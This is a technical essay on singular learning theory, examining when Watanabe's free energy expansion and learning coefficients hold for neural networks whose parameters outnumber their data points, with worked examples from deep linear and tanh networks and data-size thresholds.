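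With $\alpha=0.1$, $d=1{,}000$ and a gap of 5 between the exponents, $\log n$ must exceed 20, so $n$ must be above about 485 million. Below that, the free energy follows the larger exponent, although the theorem's $\lambda$ is the smaller one. For example, with $\lambda_1=5$, $\lambda_2=10$ and $c_2=1$, the free energy at $n=50{,}000$ is 108. The expansion's $\log n$ term is 54, and adding the correct limiting constant of 100 gives 154, which is too high.

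The threshold doesn't depend on $d$ if the gap $\lambda_2-\lambda_1$ grows in proportion to $d$. For example, if the simpler region frees a fixed share of the parameters, so that $\lambda_2-\lambda_1=0.05d$, the condition becomes $\log n>2$, and eight data points are enough at any $d$. The problem also disappears if the simpler region's share of the prior doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. It is serious when the saving in $\lambda$ stays fixed as the network grows but the simpler region's share of the prior shrinks exponentially.

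In Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof for ReLU networks, the chosen region of parameters adds 7.6 to the remainder for each redundant hidden unit. Such a unit has 12 parameters in the earlier example, which gives 0.64 per parameter. This is a cautious bound, and the full set of good parameters is larger than the region in the proof. The true figure may therefore be lower, and 0.1 per parameter is not ruled out.

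Even within one region, the first term can be slow to dominate. Watanabe's general bound on the relative error shrinks only like $1/\log n$, so halving it requires squaring the sample size. The error does shrink this slowly for $K=a^2b^2$, which is zero on two crossing axes. The exact integral is then proportional to $n^{-1/2}(\log n+1.96)$, up to exponentially small terms, but dropping the 1.96 at $n=50{,}000$ changes the free energy by only 0.17.

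### Sampling noise

Watanabe's proof first has to show that parameters with $K\ge\varepsilon$ have a negligible share of the posterior. In his regression version, he bounds that share at temperature one by a quantity proportional to $n^{d/2}e^{-n\varepsilon/4}$. The factor $n^{d/2}$ appears because he uses a lower bound of order $n^{-d/2}$ on the weight of the parameters with $K<\varepsilon$. The exponential outweighs this factor only when $n/\log n$ exceeds $2d/\varepsilon$. With $d=11$ million and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes about 5 billion data points.

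A small $\lambda$ helps here. The weight of the good parameters shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}$, so a sharper version of this step could use $\lambda$ in place of $d/2$. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the requirement would then fall to about 530,000 data points, plus whatever the constant adds. This would supply part of the defence's missing step from a small $\lambda$ to a modest data requirement.

The same estimate also requires the empirical and population losses, both measured relative to $w_0$, to differ by less than about $0.35\varepsilon$ over the whole parameter set, which is 0.035 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the model can fit unit-variance noise exactly, the difference is at least $1/2$ on average at the parameter that does so. This step therefore fails at every sample size where the model can interpolate, however small $\lambda$ is.

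Wang and Yang describe the general difficulty in terms of covering numbers. The usual proof of a uniform law of large numbers covers the parameter set with small balls and bounds the gap at their centres. The resulting bound includes a term that depends on the logarithm of the number of balls. In $d$ dimensions that logarithm grows like $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the radius. For 11 million parameters and a radius of 0.1 it is about 25 million, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Covering only the neighbourhood of the best fit improves the bound, but Wang and Yang note that such local arguments still typically require $d$ to be much smaller than $n$.

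Their conclusion that such arguments don't apply directly when $d$ is much larger than $n$ doesn't rule out better arguments. Many parameter settings give the same function, so covering the functions can take far fewer balls than covering the parameters. The argument also bounds the worst case over the parameters in the set, while the free energy is an average over all of them, so we can learn little about that average from a useless worst-case bound.

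Near the optimal set, the noise enters through $\xi_n$. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, bound the noise's contribution to the remainder by half the largest value of $\xi_n^2$, apart from terms that depend only on $\lambda$. In a regular model, this bound averages $d$ and the true contribution averages $d/2$, so the bound has the right order. The bound can also be far larger than the true contribution.

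The linear model $f(x)=a\,(u\cdot x)$ has an amplitude $a$ and a direction $u$, which is a unit vector in $p$ dimensions. The amplitude has a uniform prior from −1 to 1, and every direction is equally likely. If the true function is zero, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the noise has unit variance, then $K=a^2/2$, so $\lambda=1/2$ for every $p$.

If the direction were known, the data would rule out amplitudes above about $n^{-1/2}$. An unknown direction makes a weak signal harder to distinguish from noise, and for $p$ below $n$ the data rule out only amplitudes above about $p^{1/4}n^{-1/2}$. The free energy, measured from $nL_n(w_0)$, is therefore roughly

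$$\tfrac12\log n-\tfrac14\log p.$$

With $p=1{,}000$ and a million data points, the noise lowers the free energy by about 2. The bound from the largest value of $\xi_n^2$ allows a change of up to 1,000.

With a million dimensions and $n = 1{,}000$ data points, the same model can fit any realistic noise exactly, so the uniform law fails completely. But the noise lowers the free energy by only about 2. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, $n$ replaces $p$, and the free energy grows like $\frac14\log n$. The expansion therefore has the wrong coefficient on $\log n$ in this range, although its numerical error is small.

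The expansion can also fail when different distributions tie for closest to the truth. Nagayasu and Watanabe study a model with finitely many tied distributions, which violates the variance condition. Sampling noise makes one of them fit better by an amount of order $\sqrt n$, and the expected free energy gains a term $-\mu\sqrt n$, where $\mu$ is the expected maximum of a set of correlated Gaussians, one for each tied distribution. This term eventually exceeds $\lambda\log n$ in magnitude. Their example has only two parameters, and its sigmoid curve can fit either the rising or the falling side of a symmetric bump. A larger network may have more ties, or none if it can represent the truth.

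### Deep linear networks

In deep linear networks, where $\lambda$ and $m$ are known, $d$ can matter a great deal or not at all. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) proves that $\lambda$ in these networks is half the codimension of the solution set, where the codimension is the number of independent constraints that the solutions satisfy. For a general model, half the codimension is only an upper bound on $\lambda$, so the paper calls deep linear networks "mildly singular". It also proves that if the true matrix is zero, rearranging the layer widths doesn't change the codimension, although it can change the number of parameters drastically.

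Two networks each have 10 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a true matrix of zero. The first has hidden layers of widths 1,000 and 10, and the second has them in the opposite order. The first has 30,000 parameters and the second has 1,010,100, but both have $\lambda=50$ and $m=1$. If every weight has a standard Gaussian prior and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, direct calculation shows that the constants are also equal. The second network's remainder then has the same limit as the first's, even though the network has about 34 times as many parameters.

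However, that limit is not small. Without sampling noise the constant is about 690, while $\lambda\log n$ is 541 at $n=50{,}000$. Giving each weight a prior variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer cuts the constant to about 114 in both networks, so the constant here depends on the scale of the prior rather than the parameter count.

Depth is more troublesome, because it can raise the multiplicity. For $M$ weight matrices of size $h\times h$, a true matrix of zero and no biases, Aoyagi's general formulas reduce to

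$$\lambda=\frac{(M+1)h^2+a(M-a)}{4M},\qquad m=a(M-a)+1,$$

where $a$ is the remainder when $h$ is divided by $M$. The table gives some values for $h=100$.

| Weight matrices | $d$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3,333.5 | 3 |
| 42 | 420,000 | 2,562 | 417 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 2,550 | 1 |
| 75 | 750,000 | 2,537.5 | 1,251 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,525 | 1 |
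| 200 | 2,000,000 | 2,525 | 10,001 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,525 | 90,001 |

Murfet described this pattern to Filan as a bouncing curve whose bounces grow with depth, and said he had no clear conceptual explanation for it. Once the depth reaches the width, the bouncing stops, $\lambda$ stays constant at $h(h+1)/4$, and each extra layer adds $h$ to the multiplicity.

The deepest network in the table has 200 parameters per data point at $n=50{,}000$. Its $\log n$ term is about 27,000 and its $\log\log n$ term is about −214,000, so they sum to about −187,000. When a model contains the truth, the average penalty is the model's expected free energy minus the expected loss of the truth. This difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it cannot be negative. This proves that the remainder averages at least 187,000, whichever prior one chooses.

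The error is easiest to see in the narrowest case, $h=1$, where the network multiplies its input by $M$ numbers, each now with a uniform prior from −1 to 1. Here $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=M$. With $M=1{,}000$, the product is almost certainly smaller than $e^{-800}$, so 500 data points are not enough to distinguish any typical network from the zero function, and the penalty is zero to many decimal places. But the $\log n$ and $\log\log n$ terms add up to −1,822, and adding the limiting constant, which contains $\log(m-1)!$, brings the total to +4,775. The later terms in the series have to cancel this total, and they become negligible only when $\frac12\log n$ is far above 1,000.

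These multiplicities depend on the true matrix having a lower rank than the width of every layer. Aoyagi notes that if its rank equals the width of some layer, then $m=1$ at any depth. For 100-by-100 matrices and a true matrix of full rank, $\lambda$ is 5,000 whether the network has one layer or a thousand. Murfet pointed out that theorists know much less about deep nonlinear networks, so nobody can yet say whether their multiplicities behave like this.

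### Unproved does not mean large

No known version of Watanabe's theorem bounds the remainder uniformly in $d$. In the chain of gains the remainder grows by 0.60 per parameter, so a uniform theorem would need conditions on the prior, the curvature and the competing regions as well as a small $\lambda$. But a proof can also fail where the remainder is small. In the amplitude-and-direction model, the uniform law fails completely, yet the noise changes the free energy by only about 2.

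A large remainder isn't always harmful either. As in the $a\cdot b$ model, a constant that has settled barely affects predictions. It affects comparisons only when it differs between the two solutions or architectures being compared, as it does for the pentagon and the hexagon.

For a real classifier, the earlier bound of about 115,000 on the free energy of the CIFAR-10 labels limits the remainder without using $d$. If ResNet18 contained the true distribution of the labels, with $\lambda=5{,}000$ and $m=1$, its average penalty would lie between zero and that bound, and the $\log n$ term would be 54,000. The remainder would then average between −54,000 and 61,000, so it could be close to zero or larger than the $\log n$ term.

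## How much data is needed before the expansion holds?

The bounds on ResNet18's remainder do not determine whether 50,000 images are enough. Another way to find out is to measure how many directions in parameter space the data constrain as $n$ grows.

### The effective learning coefficient

Give each parameter a weight equal to its prior density times $e^{-nK(w)}$, average the excess population loss $K$ under this weighting, and multiply by $n$:

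$$\lambda(n)=n\,\frac{\int K(w)\,e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}.$$

This is the effective learning coefficient at $n$. It tends to $\lambda$ as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, but can be much smaller at a given $n$.

Let $\bar F(n)=-\log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$ be the free energy computed from the population loss. Its derivative is the average of $K$, which equals $\lambda(n)/n$, and $\bar F(0)=0$. Therefore

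$$\bar F(n)=\int_0^n\frac{\lambda(t)}{t}\,dt.$$

This identity is exact for every $d$ and $n$. It leaves out sampling noise, which by Jensen's inequality can only lower the expected free energy relative to $\bar F$.

The formula $\lambda\log n$ comes from treating $\lambda(t)$ as a constant. If $\lambda(t)$ stays at a value $\lambda$ from $n_0$ up to $n$, then

$$\bar F(n)=\lambda\log n+\left[\bar F(n_0)-\lambda\log n_0\right].$$

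The bracket doesn't change as data accumulate, so $\lambda\log n$ eventually outweighs it. The expansion therefore holds only if $\lambda(n)$ has a plateau, meaning that it stays constant over a range of sample sizes that is long on a logarithmic scale. One small value of $\lambda(n)$ doesn't show that there is a plateau. If the multiplicity $m$ is above 1, $\lambda(n)$ levels off very slowly, approaching $\lambda$ from below with a gap of about $(m-1)/\log n$.

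### A small coefficient without a plateau

Consider a regular model with a million parameters, a standard Gaussian prior on each, and

$$K(w)=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{w_j^2}{j^2}.$$

Every parameter matters, but the later ones matter less and less. Each direction contributes $\frac12\log(1+n/j^2)$ to the free energy. Extending the sum to infinity adds only about 0.005 when $n=10{,}000$, and a classical product formula then gives

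$$\bar F(n)\approx\frac12\log\frac{\sinh(\pi\sqrt n)}{\pi\sqrt n}\approx154.$$

The same sum gives $\lambda(n)\approx(\pi\sqrt n-1)/4$, which is 78.3. That is less than 0.02% of $d/2$ and less than 1% of $n$, so this model passes the test of having a small coefficient. The expansion still fails, whichever coefficient we put into it:

| Coefficient | Value | Value times $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|
| True $\lambda=d/2$ | 500,000 | 4.6 million |
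| $\lambda(n)$ at $n=10{,}000$ | 78.3 | 721 |
| $\lambda(n)$ at $n/\log n\approx1{,}086$ | 25.6 | 236 |

The third row uses the sample size that corresponds to the estimator's usual temperature, $\beta=1/\log n$. Its result is the closest to 154 but is still more than 50% too high. The formula fails because $\lambda(n)$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so the integral of $\lambda(t)/t$ is about twice $\lambda(n)$ and the free energy also grows like $\sqrt n$. Eventually $\lambda(n)$ levels off at $d/2$, but it takes nearly 3 trillion data points to get within 10% of that value.

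The estimator's temperature also depends on a plateau, because the derivation of $\beta=1/\log n$ treats $\lambda(t)$ as constant. In this model, the average of $nL_n$ instead matches the free energy at $\beta\approx1/4$ for any large $n$.

So a small effective coefficient shows neither that a model is singular nor that $\lambda\log n$ is accurate.

### A plateau below the true λ

Conversely, the formula can work with a coefficient other than the theorem's $\lambda$. A model with ten directions of curvature 1 and a million of curvature $10^{-12}$, again with standard Gaussian priors, is also regular, and its $\lambda$ is 500,005. But $\lambda(n)$ stays within about 10% of 5 from ten data points to a million. At $n=10{,}000$, the free energy is 46.06 and $5\log n$ is 46.05.

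The best version of the defence is that the plateau barely moves when a tiny curvature appears, even though the limiting $\lambda$ can jump from 5 to 500,005. The expansion can describe a network that isn't exactly singular, as long as there is a wide gap between the directions that matter and the ones that don't, but the power-law model has no such gap.

### A tanh network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that even a truly singular network can take astronomical amounts of data to reach its plateau. The example is a network with one input, one output and no biases,

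$$f(x)=\sum_{h=1}^{128}a_h\tanh(b_hx),$$

so it has 256 parameters. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the true function is zero.

Vaintrob writes the output as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. The population loss is then a sum of squared coefficients, one for each polynomial, or mode. Only odd modes occur, because $\tanh$ is odd. For random incoming weights between −1 and 1, the $k$th squared coefficient falls roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$. The distance from the real line to the nearest singularity of $\tanh$, which is $\pi/2$, sets this rate.

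A mode whose squared coefficient is far below $1/n$ has almost no effect on the likelihood of $n$ data points. The number of modes with a noticeable effect therefore grows only like $(\log n)^2$, and each adds at most about $1/2$ to $\lambda(n)$. Vaintrob conjectures that $\lambda(n)$ also grows like $(\log n)^2$, which would make the free energy grow like $(\log n)^3$. The results of a sampling experiment were consistent with the conjecture, although Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is notoriously finicky.

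The post says $\lambda$ is 64 for this network. Setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero gives the zero function for any incoming weights, which proves $\lambda\le64$. Vaintrob took this bound to be exact. Reaching 64 would take at least 128 odd modes, and the last of them becomes visible at about $7\times10^{21}$ data points by the $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$ rule. The post concludes that the singular structure appears only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe".

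### The learning coefficient is 5.65

The true value is much lower, because the network can also get close to zero by shrinking its incoming weights. When they are small, $\tanh$ is close to its power series, and the network's output is

$$\sum_{s\ge1}c_s\,A_s\,x^{2s-1},\qquad A_s=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_hb_h^{2s-1},$$

where the $c_s$ are constants. For the loss to be below $\varepsilon$, every $A_s$ has to be at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Consider the parameters whose incoming weights are all smaller than $\varepsilon^u$, for some $u>0$.

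1. These incoming weights occupy a share of about $\varepsilon^{uH}$ of the prior.
2. With outgoing weights of ordinary size, $A_s$ is typically of order $\varepsilon^{(2s-1)u}$. If this is already below $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the mode costs nothing. Otherwise the outgoing weights have to cancel, which has a probability of about $\varepsilon^{1/2-(2s-1)u}$.
3. If the first $i$ modes need cancelling, the exponents add up to $uH+\frac i2-ui^2$, because the first $i$ odd numbers sum to $i^2$.
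4. The exponent is smallest when $i=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor$, the largest whole number not above $\sqrt H$, and $u=1/(4i+2)$.

This gives

$$\lambda\le\frac{H+i^2+i}{4i+2},\qquad i=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor.$$

For $H=128$, $i$ is 11 and the bound is $260/46\approx5.65$. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the same expression as an exact value rather than a bound and credits it to a 2005 paper with Aoyagi.

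*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) reaches the same number from a more general bound. The bound can be read as counting how many modes it takes for their degrees (1, 3, 5 and so on) to add up to 128, the number of incoming weights. The first eleven degrees add up to 121, and the remaining 7 covers $7/23$ of the twelfth. The total, 11.30 modes, is $2\lambda$.

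In the comments on Vaintrob's post, Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory, pointed out that the learning coefficient is much lower than the post claimed. Vaintrob agreed and said Watanabe had emailed the same correction. But Vaintrob maintained that the basic problem remains, because the free energy follows the slower law until the dataset is very large.

### When does the corrected plateau begin?

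The volume argument also suggests when the plateau starts. Shrinking all $H$ incoming weights by a factor of $e$ lowers the log prior volume by $H$. It also makes the visible modes easier to cancel, which raises the log volume by $2s-1$ for the $s$th mode, or $i^2$ in total if $i$ modes are visible. Shrinking therefore gives a net increase only once $i^2$ exceeds $H$. Before that, each new mode raises $\lambda(n)$. Afterwards, the posterior moves towards smaller incoming weights, which hides further modes, and $\lambda(n)$ levels off near $\sqrt H/2$.

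So the plateau should begin when about $\sqrt H$ odd modes are visible, rather than the $H$ modes that the post's value required. The last of these has a degree of about $2\sqrt H$, and the same rule gives

$$n\approx e^{\pi\sqrt{2\sqrt H}}\approx e^{4.4H^{1/4}}.$$

| $H$ | $d$ | $\lambda$ | Start of the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 5.65 | about 3 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 15.8 | about $7\times10^{10}$ |
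| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50 | about $2\times10^{19}$ |

These estimates are rough because they ignore constant factors and treat the modes as independent. The hidden units' outputs are highly correlated, which would raise the threshold. The threshold also depends on the input distribution. Vaintrob says that for inputs on a circle the modes decay exponentially in $k$, with no square root, and the same reasoning would make the threshold exponential in $\sqrt H$.

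With the correction, Vaintrob's example needs a feasible dataset rather than an impossible one, but the general warning still holds. A network with 256 parameters and $\lambda=5.65$ needs about 12,000 data points per parameter. This contradicts the missing step in the defence, that a small $\lambda$ makes a modest dataset large enough. Until the plateau begins, $\lambda(n)$ is below its limit, so the network learns more easily than one would expect from $\lambda$.

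Gerraty objected that the exponential threshold depends on the activation function. In a two-layer linear network, $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the width, and Gerraty cites theorems by Aoyagi that give similar results for a softmax output and, under some conditions, for ReLU. The amount of data needed might then be constant in the width too. Vaintrob's argument for an exponential threshold doesn't apply in these cases, because it relies on $\lambda$ growing with $H$. But a constant $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee a constant threshold. For example, in the $a\cdot b$ model with weights of variance $1/H$, the threshold grows with $H$.

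### More inputs can bring the plateau closer

More input dimensions may narrow the gap between the singular prediction and realistic behaviour, although Vaintrob expects messier settings to widen it. With one input, there is only one mode of each odd degree, so even a modest network has to use high degrees. With 100 inputs, there are 100 modes of degree one and 171,700 of degree three. A network with 10,000 hidden units then doesn't need degrees above three, so this particular cause of the exponential delay disappears.

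Watanabe uses a network of this size, with 100 outputs, to compare two ways of learning the zero function. If the incoming weights stay at random values and only the outgoing weights are trained, the model is regular and the generalization error approaches $500{,}000/n$. If all the weights are trained, Watanabe gives an upper bound of $13{,}737/n$, even though twice as many parameters are trained.

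The second figure relies on a simplification that is valid only when the number of hidden units is enormous compared with the number of inputs, and 10,000 hidden units isn't enough. Without that simplification, the paper's bound is $170{,}000/n$, which exactly matches Kurumadani's formula. The qualitative result still holds, since 170,000 is about a third of 500,000.

Watanabe's calculation for fixed incoming weights also shows where finite data enters. With $k$ outputs, and for large $n$, the generalization error is about

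$$\frac k2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\nu_h}{n\nu_h+1},$$

averaged over the random incoming weights. Here $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_H$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that records how the hidden units' outputs vary together. Multiplying by $n$ gives $\lambda(n)$ for this model. Each direction counts fully only when $n$ is far above $1/\nu_h$. The theorem's stated assumption, that $n$ is much larger than $H$, is therefore not enough by itself to make the limit accurate. With one input, the smallest eigenvalues are so tiny that the limit $Hk/2$ is out of reach for any real dataset.

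### Modular addition and matrix factorization

Vaintrob's earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, gives two examples that are closer to practical learning problems. The first is a two-layer network that learns addition modulo a number $p$. Such networks can "grok", meaning they memorize the training examples first and generalize abruptly later.

Vaintrob is probably relying on a calculation that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel published in 2023 as *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Rubin and colleagues derived an effective potential with two competing minima, one for memorizing and one for generalizing, and grokking occurs when the generalizing minimum becomes the lower one. They used mean-field theory, which describes a wide network by the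 probability distribution of its hidden units' weights.

In Vaintrob's account, each hidden unit draws its incoming weights independently from the same distribution, and the output is approximately correct because errors average out over many units. The leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per hidden unit. This amount is an integral over the weight distribution and, unlike a learning coefficient, isn't generally a rational number. Vaintrob says that experiments confirm these predictions and that, in an idealized version, they hold until $n$ is exponential in the number of hidden units.

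Watanabe's theorem requires only the limit of $\lambda(n)$ to be rational, so an irrational coefficient doesn't contradict it. But an irrational coefficient means that the network has not yet reached its final plateau, and that the geometry of a single singularity doesn't determine the network's free energy in this range.

The second example approximates a fixed target matrix by a product of two trainable matrices. The target's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Watanabe's theory gives a reduced learning coefficient when some of these values are exactly zero. The large-$n$ limit becomes accurate only when $n$ is far above the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value. In trained networks, most singular values of the weight matrices roughly follow a power law $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5.

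We can't treat the small singular values as zero, because there is no clear gap at which to cut them off. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, the squares of the 100th and 101st singular values are $1/100$ and $1/101$. To count the first as visible and the second as zero, $n$ would have to be far above 100 and far below 101, up to a common factor that depends on the noise. Vaintrob reports that the truncated model gets both the size of the free energy and its growth with $n$ wrong, but leaves out most of the mathematics. Once $n$ is large enough to resolve every singular value, the theory for a full-rank matrix can apply.

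Vaintrob also argues that singularity is fragile, because almost any small change to the loss destroys it. The model with ten large curvatures and a million tiny ones shows that this needn't matter if there is a wide gap between the large and tiny curvatures. Vaintrob concedes in the post that worst-case bounds are a weak argument on their own, since many approximations work long before theory guarantees they will. *Learning zero* also accepts that the singular picture works for highly symmetric linear tasks and for models with around 20 parameters. Vaintrob values the empirical work on $\hat\lambda$, but wants to interpret $\hat\lambda$ as a thermodynamic measurement at a particular scale.

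### Does the estimator measure a simplified problem?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments by distinguishing, as Murfet does, between using the population loss and expanding in $n$. Vaintrob's tanh argument was already compatible with the first and is an objection only to the second.

Gietelink Oldenziel also pointed to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet. They break the distribution of text into modes, such as particular pairs of adjacent tokens, and define an effective distribution by discarding the weak ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, $\hat\lambda$ hardly changes when the effective distribution replaces the true one. On this view, the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much detail the estimate captures. As $\beta$ increases, for example, the estimate begins to include rarer token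 pairs.

This could explain why estimates are often stable even though the trained weights aren't at a minimum of the population loss. The weights may be close to a minimum for the modes the network has learned.

But the theorem's conditions are demanding. The discarded modes must barely affect the model's log-probabilities and their gradients, an assumption Chen and Murfet support with plausibility arguments. The loss also can't curve too sharply. If $M$ bounds how fast its gradient changes, $n\beta M$ must be less than the pull $\gamma$. In their experiments on Pythia-6.9B, $n\beta$ was 10 and $\gamma$ was 300, so $M$ had to be below 30. They found no published curvatures for large transformers, but cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a trained ResNet with 270,000 parameters.

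For a quadratic loss, this condition means the pull is stronger than the data in every direction. Each direction then adds less than $1/4$ to $\hat\lambda$, but $1/2$ to the true $\lambda$. The theorem therefore covers estimates that are still far from their limit, and doesn't show that a plateau exists.

Vaintrob replied that the paper simplifies the training signal, while an effective theory of learning would also have to simplify the network's weights. Still, both sides agree that $\hat\lambda$ depends on the resolution. For the free energy, it matters most whether $\hat\lambda$ stops changing over a wide range of resolutions. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law, so new modes may keep becoming visible as $n$ grows, as in the model with curvatures $1/j^2$.

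One could test this by estimating $\hat\lambda$ at values of $n\beta$ spread over several powers of ten and checking whether the estimate levels off. The pull must be weak enough that it doesn't cause a plateau itself.

### Learning capacity against sample size

A different kind of experiment changes the amount of data instead of the temperature. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the sample size as an inverse temperature and define the learning capacity as the counterpart of heat capacity. It is the quantity $C(n)$ that Chen and colleagues later estimated from the test loss of neural networks. If the excess test loss is $\lambda(n)/n$, as it is without sampling noise, then

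$$C(n)=\lambda(n)-n\,\lambda'(n).$$

$C$ and $\lambda(n)$ agree on a plateau, but $C$ is smaller while $\lambda(n)$ is rising. In the power-law model at $n=10{,}000$, for example, $C$ is 39 and $\lambda(n)$ is 78.

In physics, heat capacity often has plateaus, because a degree of freedom contributes nothing until the temperature is right for it. LaMont and Wiggins find the same pattern in statistics. For a Gaussian model with $p$ unknown means and a prior worth $n_0$ observations,

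$$C(n)=\frac{p}{2(1+n_0/n)^2}.$$

When $n=n_0$, $C$ is only a quarter of its final value, $p/2$. Getting within 10% of that value takes about 18 times as much data. Redundancy also lowers $C$, as in a mixture of two exponential distributions, which has three free parameters. With 100 observations, $C$ is 1.5 when both components are present and 0.61 when only one is. A plateau in $C$ can also end. If the unknown means have to be whole numbers, $C$ falls to zero once the data identify them.

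Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes to estimate how $C$ changes with $n$. For many architectures, $C$ was flat for very small datasets, rose steeply, and levelled off again for large ones. This is the most direct evidence for plateaus in real networks, and some of these networks had more parameters than data. But an all-convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on text showed no plateau at the largest sizes. With 14 million weights and 2 million data points, the LSTM had a $C$ of about 14,800, which is 0.2% of $d/2$ and 0.7% of $n$, and $C$ was still rising.

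Where the curves level off, the fitting method is partly responsible. Differentiating a noisy test loss magnifies the noise, so Chen and colleagues fitted $C$ with an S-shaped curve in $\log n$. An S-shaped curve levels off at both ends, whatever happens beyond the measured range. They report that a polynomial fit gave similar estimates, but the uncertainties are still large. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the estimated capacity was 231 ± 204.

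The test-loss curve gives a simpler check. On a plateau, the excess test loss falls like $1/n$. If it falls more slowly, like $n^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$, then $\lambda(n)$ grows like $n^{1-\alpha}$ and the free energy grows like a power of $n$ rather than like $\log n$. Scaling laws fitted to large language models usually have exponents well below one. If Bayesian averages of these models behave the same way, their effective learning coefficients are still rising at the dataset sizes people use.

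## Which results remain valid when parameters outnumber data?

The expansion requires a plateau, but the identity $\bar F(n)=\int_0^n\lambda(t)/t\,dt$ holds for every $d$ and $n$, even without one. Wang and Yang bound the prediction error using $\bar F$ directly, so their bound remains valid when $d>n$.

### Comparing the two losses one parameter at a time

The bound applies to Gibbs posteriors, which weight each parameter $w$ by $\varphi(w)e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$, where the loss is general and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The ordinary posterior is the case where the loss is $-\log p$ and $\beta=1$.

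Let $\ell(w)$ be the loss of $w$ on one random data point minus the loss of the best parameter $w_0$ on the same point. Its mean is the excess population loss $K(w)$. Wang and Yang assume a Bernstein-type condition: there are constants $A$ and $b$ such that, for every $w$ and every $|s|\le1/(2b)$,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{s(\ell(w)-K(w))}\le e^{s^2A\,K(w)/2}.$$

A parameter that is nearly as good as $w_0$ on average must therefore have nearly the same loss as $w_0$ on most individual data points. This condition resembles Watanabe's variance condition but is stronger. It holds with $A=32B^2+4\sigma^2$ for regression with squared error if the outputs stay between $-B$ and $B$ and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$.

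The proof never needs the two losses to be close across the whole parameter set:

1. Fix one $w$, and let $K_n(w)=L_n(w)-L_n(w_0)$ be its excess empirical loss. Applying the condition with $s=-\beta$ to $n$ independent data points gives $\mathbb E\,e^{-\beta nK_n(w)}\le e^{-c\beta nK(w)}$, where $c=1-\beta A/2$.
2. Average over the prior. The quantity $e^{-\beta nK_n(w)+c\beta nK(w)}$ has a mean of at most one for each $w$, so its prior average also has a mean of at most one, whatever $d$ is. A uniform law would have to control the worst $w$ instead.
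3. Move from the prior to the posterior. A standard inequality allows this at the cost of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The result bounds the posterior's population loss by its empirical loss plus this cost.
4. Use the condition with $s=+\beta$ to bound empirical loss by population loss, which removes the empirical loss from the right-hand side.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average excess population loss under the Gibbs posterior $\Pi_n$ then satisfies

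$$\int K\,d\Pi_n\le\frac{2}{c\,\beta n}\left[\bar F\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta A/2)\,\beta n}{2}\right)+\log\frac2\delta\right].$$

The bound contains neither $d$ nor $\lambda$. It depends on how much of the prior lies near the best function, so parameters that don't affect the prediction don't change the bound.

The bound requires the inverse temperature $\beta$ to be below both $2/A$ and $1/(2b)$, which excludes the ordinary posterior in both of Wang and Yang's examples. $\beta$ must be less than a ninth of its ordinary value for regression with $B=\sigma=1$, and less than a sixteenth for logistic loss.

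Network size can also enter through $B$. The factor in front of the bracket is smallest at $\beta=1/A$, where it equals $4A/n$. Suppose a ReLU network has one input between 0 and 1, 1,000 hidden units, and weights up to 1. Its output can reach 1,000, so $A$ is at least 32 million. With 50,000 data points, the factor is about 2,600. A prior that keeps the outputs bounded as the network grows avoids this.

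### The same condition controls sampling noise

Wang and Yang use their condition to bound prediction error, but it also leads to a bound on the free energy. Let $F_n^\beta=-\log\int e^{-\beta nK_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, which is the free energy at inverse temperature $\beta$, measured from $\beta nL_n(w_0)$. Averaging the inequality in the first step over the prior and applying Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on its mean. The earlier argument that noise can only lower the expected free energy gives an upper bound. Together,

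$$\bar F(c\beta n)\le\mathbb E\,F_n^\beta\le\bar F(\beta n).$$

The two ends differ by the integral of $\lambda(t)/t$ from $c\beta n$ to $\beta n$. At $\beta=1/A$, $c$ is $1/2$, so the difference is at most $\log2\approx0.69$ times the largest $\lambda(t)$ in that range. On a plateau of height $\lambda$, sampling noise therefore lowers the expected free energy by at most $0.69\lambda$, regardless of $d$.

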